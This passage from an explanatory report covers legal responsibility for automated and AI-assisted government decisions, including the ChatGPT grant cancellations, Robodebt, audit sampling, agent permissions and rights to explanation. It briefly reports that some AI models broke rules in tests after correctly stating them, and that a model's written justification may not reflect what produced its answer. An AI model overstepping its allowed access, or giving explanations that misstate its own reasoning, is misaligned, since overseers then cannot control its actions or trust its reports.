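McMahon ruled on 7 May 2026 that the cancellations violated the First Amendment by penalising particular viewpoints, and the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection by using race, religion, sex and similar characteristics as grounds for ending grants. She also found that DOGE had no statutory authority to cancel grants, because Congress had given that power to the chairperson and an executive order could not transfer it. She called McDonald's name on the notices a "fig leaf". The government itself had told the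 Supreme Court that DOGE was purely advisory.

The finding on authority concerned who made the decisions, so it does not bar officials from using ChatGPT altogether. If McDonald had run the same prompt and made the decisions himself, the authority ground would have been much weaker, but the constitutional grounds would have remained.

It is also unclear how much difference ChatGPT made. DOGE listed about 1,477 grants to cancel, and McMahon counted 1,057 that lost their funding because of a DEI label, so roughly 400 others lost theirs without such a label. For many grants, the model may have supplied a justification for a decision that Fox and Cavanaugh would have made anyway.

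McMahon ordered the government to withdraw the notices and inform every affected recipient, but did not order it to pay the money immediately. The government appealed to the Second Circuit on 6 July. The American Council of Learned Societies (ACLS), one of the plaintiffs, told recipients that the government still had to comply in the meantime and urged them to apply for reinstatement by 13 July.

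According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, McMahon ordered on 5 August that 2.5 per cent of the grant money be held in reserve for possible legal fees, though the plaintiffs had asked for 15 per cent. The government's appeal was still pending in late August. ACLS and its co-plaintiffs have a separate appeal over the closure of the endowment's offices and programmes.

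### What a judgment against the authority leaves open

The ruling did not decide whether anyone was personally at fault. The plaintiffs sued Fox and Cavanaugh only in their official capacities, and McMahon awarded no damages. An authority or a disciplinary body has to examine personal fault separately, often years later. The Australian government agreed in 2020 to settle a class action over Robodebt. In 2024, the public service commission reported that 12 current and former officials had breached the code of conduct a total of 97 times.

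Nobody examined the supplier's part either. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, was not a party, and it would be hard to fault a company for answers to a question as loose as Fox's. In other cases, the supplier may have hidden a known defect, but the person harmed usually has no contract with it. From 9 December 2026, new EU product liability rules will cover software and will not require proof of fault. But they apply only to injury, damaged property and destroyed data, so a lost benefit payment would not qualify by itself. Normally only the authority can pursue the supplier, and only if its contract with the supplier provides for that.

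A judgment also does not ensure that anyone learns from the error. McMahon barred the government from cancelling these grants again on the same grounds, but did not tell any agency how to use chatbots. Even finding out what had happened was difficult. The government first produced 27 documents, none of which mentioned ChatGPT. It handed over about 3,700 more after McMahon ordered it to complete the record.

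People who fear punishment also have a reason to stay quiet. Aviation deals with this by keeping accident investigations separate from proceedings about blame. An authority could do the same for serious errors involving AI, provided it does not use this separation to withhold the findings from claimants.

### Should the system have a legal status of its own?

Some people would close the gap by making the AI system itself legally responsible. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated autonomous robots "electronic persons", responsible for the damage they cause. The law already treats companies as persons, and New Zealand has made a river a legal person. An AI system's own insurance or fund could compensate victims without a long dispute about who made the mistake.

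But the money would have to come from people or companies, and a legislature could simply require them to insure the system. Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant warned in *Of, For, and By the People* (2017) that owners could use an artificial person to shield themselves from liability. A company can also shield its owners, but it has directors who fear fines and prison. In 2024, Utah barred its public bodies from recognising AI as a legal person.

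The case for giving AI systems legal personhood is especially weak in public administration, because the claimant can already bring a claim against the authority, which has the power to change the decision. Making the AI system a second defendant would give the authority something else to blame. O'Keefe and colleagues' proposal to give AI agents legal duties but no rights is more useful, because it sets a standard for testing an agent while people remain liable.

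Albania has come closest to giving software a public office, at least in name. In September 2025 its prime minister, Edi Rama, presented Diella, a virtual assistant from the government's online services portal, as a "minister" that would rid public procurement of corruption. The constitution allows only people eligible for parliament to become ministers. The president's decree therefore made Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister, and did not appoint Diella to the cabinet.

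An official with the power to bind the contracting body also has to sign the contract award, because software cannot. Rama is politically responsible for Diella. If a losing bidder believes that Diella scored the bids wrongly, its complaint is against the contracting body.

The title could still do harm if officials treat Diella's recommendation as an instruction from a minister. A bidder can't bribe software but might bribe the people who set its criteria or control its data. An examiner should ask who those people are, whatever the system's title.

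Italy has taken the opposite approach. Article 14 of its Law 132 of 2025 lets public bodies use AI only to support their decisions. It requires them to ensure that the people affected can find out how the system works and that its use can be traced. The person who decides remains solely responsible for the decision and for the procedure in which the AI was used.

This rules out the defence that the US government tried, and a claimant in Italy always has a human decision to challenge. But "solely responsible" could turn the official into a moral crumple zone. The same article requires public bodies to train their staff and organise the responsible use of AI, but with the resources they already have. If an Italian office gives its officials too little time to check their files, the law places responsibility on the people least able to change the workload. Courts could avoid this by reading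 the rule as settling only who makes the decision, not who is at fault for a mistake in it.

### Assigning responsibility for one refusal

The woman whose pain was missing from the summary needed eight points for the benefit, and the officer gave her six. A physiotherapist's letter in the file described severe pain when she washed and dressed. The supplier of the summary tool had built it on another company's language model, and had switched to a new version of that model on 1 March.

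The examiner can proceed in five steps:

1. **Correct the decision.** The department answers for the refusal in law, so it should reassess the claim and pay any arrears without waiting for an investigation.
2. **Find out what caused the refusal.** An officer who has not seen the summary assesses the full file. If the result were still six points, the summary would be faulty but would not have caused the refusal. Here the letter adds four points, which brings the score to ten.
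3. **Examine each party's part.** For each one, the examiner asks what it had a duty to do, what it knew or should have known, and what it had the power to change.
4. **Match the consequence to the finding.** Discipline requires personal fault, and recovering money from a supplier requires a breach of contract or another legal ground. The duty to repair the process should go to someone who can change it, even if that person did nothing wrong.
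5. **Look for other victims.** The same fault has probably affected other claims.

The third step might produce these findings:

| Party | What the examiner checks | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Official | Whether she could open the letter, had time to read it and was free to depart from the summary | She could open it, but had 18 minutes for a 45-minute file. No personal fault. |
| Authority | Who approved the tool, tested it and set the workload | A manager kept the 18-minute limit after a trial had shown that summaries left out evidence. Serious fault. |
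| Supplier | Whether it tested the new version and gave the notice its contract required | It tested the version but gave no notice. Breach of contract. |
| Developer | Whether it concealed a known defect or misdescribed what the model could do | It had warned that summaries could omit important facts. No fault found. |

Slightly different facts would change these findings. If the officer had been given 45 minutes and had never opened the letter, she would be partly at fault. If the supplier had announced the update and the department had ignored the message, the department could not blame the supplier for the lack of notice. If the developer had hidden test results showing that the new version often dropped reports of pain, it would share the fault. The supplier's breach does not reduce the manager's fault, because responsibility is not a fixed amount to divide up.

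Suppose the department has refused 6,000 claims since 1 March. Officers use the full files to reassess a random sample of 300 and find 12 claims that the department should have paid. That is 4 per cent, which suggests about 240 wrongful refusals in all. The department should then reassess the other 5,700 claims itself, because the people it wrongly refused have no way of knowing that a summary left something out.

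## Building checks inside the public authority

The department with the faulty summaries had kept the full files and was willing to reopen some of them, so it could estimate how many people it had wrongly refused. People inside an authority are well placed to make such checks because they can read a system's settings and switch it off the same day, while a court usually sees one case at a time, months after the decision. But insiders can also hide what they find, as officials in Australia did.

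### Robodebt

Australia's Department of Human Services (DHS) paid social security benefits and, from 2015 to 2019, ran the debt-recovery scheme known as Robodebt. The scheme was simple automation, not machine learning. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), it took a person's annual income from tax records, divided it by 26 and treated the result as their income for each fortnight. If that figure was higher than the income the person had reported at the time, DHS asked for evidence to the contrary. Anyone who could not supply it got a demand for repayment, in some cases for benefits dating back to 2010–11.

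Suppose a woman has no work for ten fortnights, claims benefits and truthfully reports that she earned nothing. She then finds a job, stops claiming and earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the other 16 fortnights of the year. Her income for the year is A$32,000, an average of A$1,231 a fortnight. Robodebt would treat her as having under-reported her income by A$1,231 in each of her ten fortnights on benefits. The division is correct, but the law based her benefit on what she earned in each fortnight. To clear herself, she might have to find payslips from a job she had left years before.

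In November 2014, before the scheme began, government lawyers advised the Department of Social Services (DSS), which was in charge of benefits policy, that averaging "did not accord with legislation", as the Australian legal magazine LSJ reports. A royal commission, a public inquiry with powers to compel evidence, later found no sign that DSS passed this advice to DHS at the time. But it found that Mark Withnell, a DHS general manager, knew by March 2015 that DSS considered the plan unlawful. That month a cabinet committee approved the scheme based on a proposal that mentioned neither averaging nor the legal obstacle. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Withnell had intentionally misled DSS officers while the departments were preparing the proposal.

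By late 2016 DHS was sending more than 20,000 notices a week, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman opened an investigation after heavy public criticism. Under pressure, a DSS lawyer wrote a second advice that was more favourable to the scheme. The royal commission found that this advice was wrong. DSS gave the Ombudsman both advices with an explanation that falsely suggested DHS had changed its plan after the first one. The anti-corruption body found that Serena Wilson, a senior DSS official, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman.

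In April 2017 the Ombudsman concluded that Robodebt complied with the law. The Canberra Times' *Doubts over robodebt lawfulness should have been obvious to senior ACT* reports that, in the royal commission's view, this conclusion gave the scheme "a veneer of legitimacy", and the acting Ombudsman should have confronted the legal question by getting outside advice.

People who appealed often won. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* refers to numerous decisions against averaging by the Administrative Appeals Tribunal's first tier. DHS did not challenge these decisions in a higher court, where a defeat would have set a precedent, and it kept using the method for everyone else. The tribunal did not routinely publish first-tier decisions, so other recipients could not easily find them. In 2018 an outside law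 firm sent DSS a draft advice that averaging was unlawful, and DSS left it as a draft.

In November 2019, the government stopped raising debts based solely on averaging. By then a test case had reached the Federal Court, and the Solicitor-General had advised two months earlier that aspects of the method broke social security law.

The government had expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years, according to the Australian Greens' *Robodebt*. In 2021 the Federal Court found that the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people and had collected A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The government cancelled the debts, refunded the money and paid A$112 million to settle a class action. In September 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million, subject to the court's approval, after recipients reopened the case using evidence from the royal commission. The commission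 had also heard from mothers whose children died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

The anti-corruption body investigated six people and cleared four of corrupt conduct. It did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors, because key statements they made to its investigators are not admissible in a criminal trial.

### The steps, and how each becomes a formality

Before an authority buys or builds a system, it should write down what the system is for, which decisions it may influence, what it may not do and which legal provision permits it. It should keep this entry in an inventory of all its automated systems. The entry should be specific enough for an auditor to notice when a fraud team starts using a score meant for something else. An entry that describes "a tool to improve compliance" and cites the statute that created the authority meets the requirement only in form. The entry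 should also list any contrary legal advice. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) recommended that officials either finalise draft legal advice within three months or record why they will not.

The same document should name an official with the power to stop the system. That official needs an off switch that works, a deputy, and a way to keep paying benefits by hand. An official who first needs the consent of the manager whose budget depends on the system's savings does not have that power in practice. An examiner can ask when someone last rehearsed a shutdown and how long it took.

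Next, the authority limits the data the system can read and the actions it can take. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's technology regulator, IMDA, recommends blocking the system's access to files it should not open. Telling the system not to open files it can still access is a weaker safeguard, because some models have broken rules in tests after correctly stating them.

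Before using an AI tool, the authority should test it on its own closed cases, with the officials who will use it working at their normal pace. A supplier's accuracy figure from another country cannot replace this test. The authority should decide in advance how many errors, and of what kind, would lead it to reject the tool, because without a pass mark almost any result can look encouraging afterwards. It should repeat the test whenever the software or its use changes significantly.

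Records have to be detailed enough for someone to reconstruct a decision years later. They should include the data as they stood that day, the software version, the output, what the official saw and changed, and the official's reasons. A log showing only that someone clicked "approve" at 10.42 is not enough. The authority needs to keep the original output because a language model may answer the same question differently if it is run again.

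Once the system is running, the authority should examine a random sample of its decisions. It should also collect reports of faults from front-line staff, who often notice them before managers do. Staff will soon stop reporting faults if nobody responds, so each report should go to a named person with a deadline. The legal adviser and internal auditor should be able to see the full list of reports, which should also include cases the authority loses at tribunal. Australia's Robodebt royal commission recommended a system for bringing significant tribunal decisions to the attention of the head of the Department of Social Services.

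Finally, the authority has to suspend a faulty system and correct its past decisions, including decisions about people who never complained. DHS paused Robodebt in January 2017, but it used the pause to work on problems with recipients' experience of the rollout and then resumed with averaging still in place. An authority can guard against this by writing down beforehand what will trigger a suspension and who must confirm that the fault is gone.

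### What 299 decisions can show

The size of the sample depends on the error rate the authority wants to rule out. If 1 per cent of its decisions are wrong, the chance that 299 randomly chosen decisions are all right is 0.99²⁹⁹, or 4.95 per cent. An auditor who checks 299 random decisions and finds no error can therefore conclude, with 95 per cent confidence, that the true error rate is below about 1 per cent. With 298 decisions the chance would be just over 5 per cent, so 299 is the smallest sample that gives this confidence.

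A sample of 299 is enough whether the authority makes 50,000 decisions a year or two million. But with two million decisions, an error rate just under 1 per cent would still mean almost 20,000 wrong ones. If the auditor finds one error among the 299, the sample only rules out rates above about 1.6 per cent. To allow for one error and still show a rate below 1 per cent, the auditor has to plan from the start to check 473 decisions.

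A sample with no errors can also hide a problem in a small group. If one claimant in 20 needs an interpreter, a sample of 299 will contain about 15 such people. Fifteen correct decisions rule out only error rates above about 18 per cent, so the authority would need a separate sample of 299 from this group to reach the same standard.

Checking flagged cases cannot replace checking a random sample. In the earlier example of 40,000 benefit claims, 16 per cent of the flagged claims were wrong, compared with 2 per cent of all claims. Checking more flagged files would not reveal the wrong claims that the tool had missed. Complaints cannot replace a random sample either, because they are also selective.

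The reviewer must also check the decision against the right standard. An auditor who tested only whether Robodebt had divided annual income by 26 correctly might have found no errors in 299 calculations. The scheme would have failed the audit almost at once if the auditor had compared the debts with payslips and the Social Security Act. Someone with legal training should help define what counts as an error. The reviewer should also assess each file before seeing the original result.

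### American rules and the April 2026 deadline

Russell Vought, director of the White House budget office, issued the main American rules in memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025). It requires federal agencies to adopt minimum practices for high-impact AI. They must test it before use, write an impact assessment, monitor it, train its operators, arrange suitable human oversight, offer human review or an appeal where appropriate, and collect feedback. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review the impact assessment, and an official must sign to accept the remaining risk. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document all this or stop using the system.

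An agency can avoid the requirements in several ways. It can run a pilot without meeting all of them if the pilot is "of limited scale and duration", a phrase the memorandum does not define. It can waive a requirement that would increase risk overall or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. It can also decide that a system is not high-impact after all. The agency's chief AI officer certifies pilots and grants waivers, but is also responsible for promoting AI in the agency. Vought states that the memorandum creates no rights for the public, so a person harmed by an untested system cannot sue under the memorandum alone.

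For *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop asked 28 agencies about their compliance. The Department of Veterans Affairs had filled in all nine compliance fields for its 90 deployed high-impact uses and withdrawn four others from deployment. The Labor Department reported full compliance for its single high-impact use, a tool that removes personal details from documents.

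Other answers were less convincing. NASA said its one high-impact use had proper guardrails, but its own inventory showed an unfinished monitoring plan and no completed independent review. The Energy Department reclassified both of its deployed high-impact uses, which freed them from the requirements. The Environmental Protection Agency reclassified one system and had not met all the requirements for another. The departments of Justice, Homeland Security, Health, Commerce and Transportation had neither replied nor published an updated inventory. Homeland Security's uses include Mobile Fortify, a biometric app that agents use to identify people from photographs.

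FedScoop found hardly any waivers. The one it describes excused a document-search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory from independent review, although the Energy Department had not classed the tool as high-impact. A low number of waivers is poor evidence of compliance, because a waiver requires a written risk assessment and yearly recertification, while an agency that reclassifies a system avoids all the minimum practices. An examiner should ask for the reasons behind each reclassification and check whether the system's use changed.

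### The European and Singaporean rules

The EU AI Act puts duties on both the provider of a high-risk system and the organisation that uses it (the deployer). Article 14 requires providers to design the system so that people can understand its limits, override it and stop it. Under Article 26, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, monitor the system, and keep the logs they control for at least six months. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the regulator. Article 27 requires public bodies to assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before first use and send the result to the regulator.

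These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* reports that an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act. The list includes systems that assess eligibility for public benefits, but it does not clearly include tax risk scores, because the Act's preamble says that systems for administrative tax proceedings should not count as law-enforcement AI.

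Singapore launched its framework for AI agents in January 2026 and updated it in May and June. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes that the framework is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. The framework is the most practical of the three on permissions and approvals, although many of its examples are companies' accounts of their own products.

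| Step | US memorandum | EU AI Act | Singapore's framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the role | Purpose and expected benefit | Use, people affected and risks | Permitted uses and limits |
| Name who is in charge | An official accepts the risk | Overseers with training and authority | A person, department or supervising agent for each agent |
| Limit data and access | Data must suit the purpose | Input data must be relevant and representative | Only the access the task needs |
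| Test | Before use | Mainly the provider's duty | Before and after release |
| Keep records | Traceability where possible | Logs for at least six months | Every agent action |
| Review decisions | Periodic human review where feasible | Monitoring | Regular audits of human approvals |
| Report faults | Feedback from users and the public | Reports to provider and regulator | User reports and automatic alerts |
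| Suspend | Stop systems that do not comply | Suspend systems that present a risk | Procedures for taking agents offline |

As written, the European rules are the strongest, because a regulator outside the authority receives the assessments and incident reports. But their six-month requirement for keeping logs is short, since a benefit dispute can easily last longer. Neither the American nor the European impact assessment has to identify the statute that allows the system to take part in the decision, so an authority should add this itself.

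Robodebt would probably have fallen outside both sets of rules. The American memorandum excludes systems "whose behavior is defined only by human-defined rules", and the preamble to the EU AI Act has a similar exclusion. Robodebt's calculation divided a number by 26, which is not AI under either definition. An authority that wants to prevent another Robodebt should apply the eight steps to any automated system that can affect people's rights, however simple its software.

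### Identities and permissions for agents

Unlike a benefit calculator, which does the same thing for every official who uses it, an AI agent may act for several officials with different powers, hand work to other agents and contact systems in other public bodies. The OECD working group's members come from governments with different legal traditions, but they agree that agents' capabilities are developing faster than the arrangements for governing them.

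IMDA recommends giving each agent its own verifiable identity, tied to a person, a department or a supervising agent, and listing all agents in one central system. The log should record in what capacity the agent acted, for example on behalf of a particular caseworker. If ten agents share one account and one of them opens a tax file without permission, an auditor cannot tell which one did it. The central list also lets an authority find and remove agents that staff set up for a project and then forgot.

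By default, an agent's permissions should be limited to its task, expire when the task ends and not be transferable to another agent. Officials should not be able to give an agent access they do not have themselves. IMDA acknowledges that current identity systems struggle when agents start other agents. An authority could set a simple limit, such as letting an agent start one helper that cannot start others. It should also record each delegation and check that the law allows it. Permission to read a file does not necessarily include the power to decide the case, and an official who lacks that power cannot pass it to software.

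Some actions should wait for a person's approval, especially payments, deletions and messages to outsiders. IMDA suggests refusing the agent permission by default if the person responsible is unreachable. It also describes how Dayos, a software company, sorted its own IT requests by how serious a mistake would be, whether staff could reverse it and how feasible human review was. An agent handles the 60 per cent of requests with the lowest risk, such as password resets, and a reviewer checks a selection every two weeks. For another 30 per cent, the agent proposes a solution and an engineer approves it. The agent does not handle the remaining 10 per cent, which include security changes. A public authority could use the same criteria, but it should not treat a wrongful benefit refusal as easily reversible just because it can pay the money later.

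### When several bodies' agents act together

Suppose a council's AI agent for housing asks the tax authority's agent for an applicant's income. The tax agent gets an employment record from a third body's agent, but the record belongs to someone else with the same name, and the council refuses the application. The council answers for the refusal because the law gives it that decision. The tax authority has to explain why it passed on the record and whether it had the power to do so, and the third body has to explain the mix-up.

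The three bodies should agree in advance who corrects such an error, who tells the other recipients of the record, and who can stop the exchange. They also need a shared case number so that an investigator can match their logs. Testing each agent on its own is not enough. IMDA warns that agents working together can behave in ways that such tests do not predict.

Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) argue in *Law at the Speed of AI* that existing technical standards leave a "legal attribution gap". The standards can show that an agent exists and that a computer system authorised it to act, but not who is legally responsible for the agent, under what legal authority it acted, or whether someone validly granted that authority. The difference between technical permission and legal authority would have mattered in *Khan*, where HMRC's computer had every technical permission to issue a penalty but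 the statute required an officer to do so.

The proposed remedy, Autonomy Under Law, is a register that ties every AI agent to at least one identified legal person. Each agent would carry machine-readable legal terms, and software would check each of its acts against those terms and the law in force at the time. Revoking the registration would end the agent's authority. The proposal also raises the question of which agent prevails when two agents of the same organisation take conflicting actions.

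The register is the most useful part for public administration because it would let a citizen or another authority find out who answers for an agent that has contacted them. The automatic legal check is more doubtful. It could work for a spending limit or an expiry date, but with open terms such as "reasonable" it would again pass discretion to software designers. Blycha and colleagues themselves list legislation and empirical testing among the open questions.

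### Can an authority police itself?

*The Administrative State and Artificial Intelligence* (Haim, 2024) argues for relying mainly on checks of this kind. Haim calls them the "internal law" of algorithms, meaning the guidelines, procedures and quality controls by which an agency governs its own use of algorithms. A court reviews occasional cases and looks for individual errors, whereas a faulty algorithm affects thousands of people in the same way. Courts also rarely examine some choices, such as whom an agency investigates. Legislatures cannot specify in advance which safeguards will work in a particular office.

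Haim draws partly on evidence from older problems. Repeated reforms and lawsuits failed to make American disability decisions accurate and consistent, while quality programmes inside agencies sometimes did better. Internal rules can also cover details that a statute would miss. For example, they can specify how an official should use an algorithm's output, instead of just requiring that a human remain in the loop.

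But an agency can use internal rules to avoid public scrutiny. If an algorithm's recommendation binds the officials who decide claims, it works much like a regulation, which an American agency normally has to publish in draft for public comment. Haim treats the boundary between internal guidance and binding rules as unsettled, and lists resistance, misaligned incentives and conflicting goals as obstacles to internal governance.

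Robodebt shows how serious incentive problems can be. Neilson (2023), in *‘Compromised’ in-house lawyers condemned in robodebt report*, reports the royal commission's finding that the legal teams of both departments were "compromised". A lawyer had identified the central flaw before the scheme began, so the departments did not lack expertise. But they had promised savings to ministers, and officials who raised the legal problem would have put those savings at risk. The American reclassifications are much less serious, but there too the agency that wants to use a system decides whether the safeguards apply to that system.

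Haim is right that insiders are usually best placed to find faults, and Australia's external checks took years to stop Robodebt, but this does not mean insiders should control who learns of the faults. An internal auditor could send the results of each random sample to the national audit office and to management at the same time. The law could also require an authority to give the ombudsman a complete list of its legal advice on a system, including drafts. Haim accepts a role for outside law of this sort, including requirements for transparency and oversight by other agencies.

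The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended a body with the power to monitor and audit automated decisions, and a legal duty on heads of departments to help the Ombudsman's investigations. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, the government has since implemented the recommendations on the budget process and on dealing with the Ombudsman. It promised only to consider the audit body, according to iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*. A duty to help may not deter an official determined to mislead an investigator, but an audit body that could open the legal files itself would not have to rely on that official's account.

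## Challenging a decision from outside

An audit body with access to an authority's files has a large advantage over the person a decision affects, who may have only a letter. That person has to find out that a system was involved, get reasons, obtain evidence about the system, prove an error of law and persuade a court to order a useful remedy, and a good case can fail at any of these steps.

### Learning that a system was involved

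A refusal letter usually looks the same whether an official or a program wrote it. Public inventories list systems but do not link them to individual decisions. The scholars who lost their humanities grants learned of ChatGPT's role only because they sued.

Under the GDPR, people can ask whether an organisation made an automated decision about them, and can obtain "meaningful information about the logic involved". But this right mainly covers decisions based solely on automated processing, so an authority can reply that an official made the decision. It is often better to ask for every score, flag and generated summary that the authority holds about the person. These are personal data even if an official made the final decision. The authority may still refuse if disclosure would harm tax collection or fraud detection, and many risk scores are used for those purposes.

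Time is another obstacle. In England, a claimant normally has to apply for judicial review within three months of the decision. An authority has one month to answer a request for personal data and can take three if the request is complex. Someone who waits for the answer before going to court may miss the deadline.

### Three causes of opacity

If the authority admits that a risk model flagged the claim, what the claimant needs next depends on why the model is hard to understand. Jenna Burrell's *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016) identifies three causes of opacity, and each needs a different remedy.

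If the cause is secrecy, the remedy is an order to disclose the information, either to the public or in confidence to a court.

Even a published system can be opaque to people without the expertise to read it. Anyone may be allowed to read the code of a benefit calculator, but few claimants or judges can understand it. They need someone to explain it to them, such as a court-appointed expert, an audit office or a charity with programmers.

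An engineer can inspect every number in a complex model and still not know why it flagged a particular claim, so disclosing the code would achieve little. The court needs tests of how the model behaves, or the authority must use a simpler model.

An authority may say that an AI system's decision is too complex to explain when the real obstacle is a confidentiality clause in its contract. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, notes that secrecy and complexity differ in law but similarly leave the people concerned unable to tell whether the decision had an acceptable reason. A judge should therefore ask what the obstacle is before accepting that an explanation is impossible.

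### Explanations made after the fact

Tools that explain a complex model from outside can describe how it generally treats each kind of information (a global explanation) or why it reached one particular result (a local explanation).

Suppose a model flags any claim that scores 70 or more, and a woman's claim scores 74. If the authority removes her three changes of address from the data and runs the model again, the score falls to 66. Her claim would not have been flagged without those changes, and she can argue that moving house is legally irrelevant to her benefit.

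The method can also mislead. Suppose the score is 85, and disregarding either the addresses or a missing bank statement lowers it by only 10 points. A tool that changes one fact at a time will report that neither was decisive, although disregarding both would lower the score to 65 and clear her.

Critics conclude that such explanations are unsafe for important decisions. Cynthia Rudin argued in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2019 that an explanation which matched the model perfectly would make the model unnecessary. Any simpler explanation must be wrong in some cases, and the claimant cannot know whether hers is one of them.

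Daly replies that courts also have to reconstruct human motives after the fact. Daly imagines a letter that opens a fraud audit by setting out what counts as fraud in law, which factors the authority considered and why some weighed more than others. Taxpayers now get much less. Caputo adds that people often cannot report accurately what influenced their own judgements, but warns that if courts simply demand reasons for AI outputs, agencies will learn to supply convincing explanations that do not show that the system works.

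Daly's comparison is strongest for explanations that come from experiments on the model. An authority can run the same file through the software again with one fact removed, whereas an official would remember the first decision. The comparison is much weaker when a language model writes its own justification, because that text may have little to do with what produced the answer.

Whether a challenger needs to know the true cause of a decision depends on what they have to prove. A discrimination claim depends on the true cause, so a plausible explanation is not enough. If the question is whether the evidence supports a refusal, a tribunal can examine the evidence itself and ignore the model. Abiri accepts that an authority need not be able to trace how the system produced every output, provided that it publishes stable principles for the system, gives plain written reasons for serious decisions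 and offers a genuine review.

### What EU law entitles people to know

The Court of Justice set a standard for explanations in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated check by Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy enough. Dun & Bradstreet resisted explaining the check, citing trade secrecy.

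The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation, in a form she could understand, of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step in the calculation would meet that requirement, but it might be enough to tell her how much the result would have changed if her data had been different. The Court therefore accepted the kind of local explanation that Daly defends, though the words "actually applied" rule out an invented reason.

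On trade secrets, the Court ruled that the company must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the two sides' interests. National law cannot automatically rule out access whenever a trade secret is involved. The judgment also applies to public authorities, but only where the automated processing counts as the decision.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act goes further by also covering decisions that an official takes "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk system. The person affected can demand a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

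This right has formally applied since 2 August 2026. That summer's amending regulation postponed the main rules on high-risk systems, but *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, published by the privacy think tank FPF, lists no postponement for Article 86. The right's practical value is uncertain. The rules that define which systems are high-risk are among those postponed to 2 December 2027, so an authority could argue that no system yet qualifies. A claimant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, which already exists. No court appears to have settled the point.

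Older systems may have longer to comply. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) gives August 2030 as a separate deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities, and Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, written when the amendments were only a proposal, gives the same date. The extra time applies to systems that were in use before the high-risk rules took effect and have not been significantly redesigned since. People may also not know that they have anything to ask about, because Article 26(11)'s duty to inform them has a grace period, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including user/subject right entered into force*.

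The Council of Europe is a human-rights organisation separate from the EU. Its convention on AI would require states to give people enough information to contest decisions that AI made or substantially influenced. The convention is not yet in force. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists 21 signatories, including the UK and the United States. Only the EU has ratified it, on 15 May 2026, according to the Council of Europe.

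To take effect, the convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states, followed by a waiting period of just over three months. A ratification by the EU does not count toward those three because the EU is not a member state. Even if four more ratifications had arrived in early December 2026, the convention could not have taken effect before April 2027. In countries such as Britain, claimants could not enforce it in court unless parliament passed a law to implement it.

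### Getting evidence about the system: SyRI and BOSCO

To find out whether a system treats a whole group wrongly, a challenger needs the system's rules, test results or code, because an explanation of one decision does not show this. Courts in the Netherlands and Spain have ruled against governments that withheld such information, though in quite different kinds of case.

SyRI was a Dutch system that combined up to 17 categories of government data, including records on work, benefits, taxes and housing, to flag people who might be committing fraud. The government did not publish the risk model or its indicators because it feared that fraudsters would adapt. It also had no duty to tell people that SyRI had flagged them, so hardly anyone could bring an individual case, and civil-society organisations sued instead.

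On 5 February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the SyRI legislation violated the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim and that new technology could serve it. But an interference with private life must strike a fair balance, and the court could not check whether this one did. The government said that SyRI was a simple decision tree, but did not provide enough information for anyone to verify this. The authorities had used SyRI only in so-called problem neighbourhoods, and the court could not tell whether the safeguards against discrimination worked. The government did not appeal.

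The organisations did not have to prove that SyRI had wrongly flagged anyone. Secrecy would have defeated an individual's claim, but here the court counted it against the state. Like the Slovak court in the eKasa case, the Dutch court treated safeguards as inadequate if nobody could check them.

BOSCO, the Spanish system, checks whether people qualify for a discount on their electricity bills. The Civio Foundation, a transparency organisation, had found that people who appeared to qualify were being turned down, and in 2018 it asked for the source code. The government refused, citing intellectual property and security. Civio lost in two courts before Spain's Supreme Court ruled in its favour on 11 September 2025.

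The Supreme Court held that intellectual property does not automatically outweigh the public's right to information. It gave particular weight to the program's role in determining whether people receive a social benefit. If software applies the law, citizens must be able to check that it does so correctly. The court also found that the security risk did not justify keeping the whole code secret, since openness can help expose weaknesses and get them repaired.

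Source code was the right thing to ask for because BOSCO follows coded rules. A programmer and a lawyer can compare each rule with the regulations and find any line that wrongly excludes someone. The code of a machine-learning system would reveal much less, so a challenger would do better to ask for test results, error rates by group and permission to run test cases. The case took seven years, which is far too long to help someone who cannot pay this winter's electricity bill.

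### When courts presume that the computer is right

Horizon, the accounting system of Britain's state-owned Post Office, shows the harm that can follow when the challenger has no such evidence. It was ordinary software made by Fujitsu, with no machine learning. When it showed money missing from a branch, the Post Office demanded the sum from the subpostmaster who ran the branch and often prosecuted for theft or false accounting. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon data. The Post Office itself prosecuted about 700 of them.

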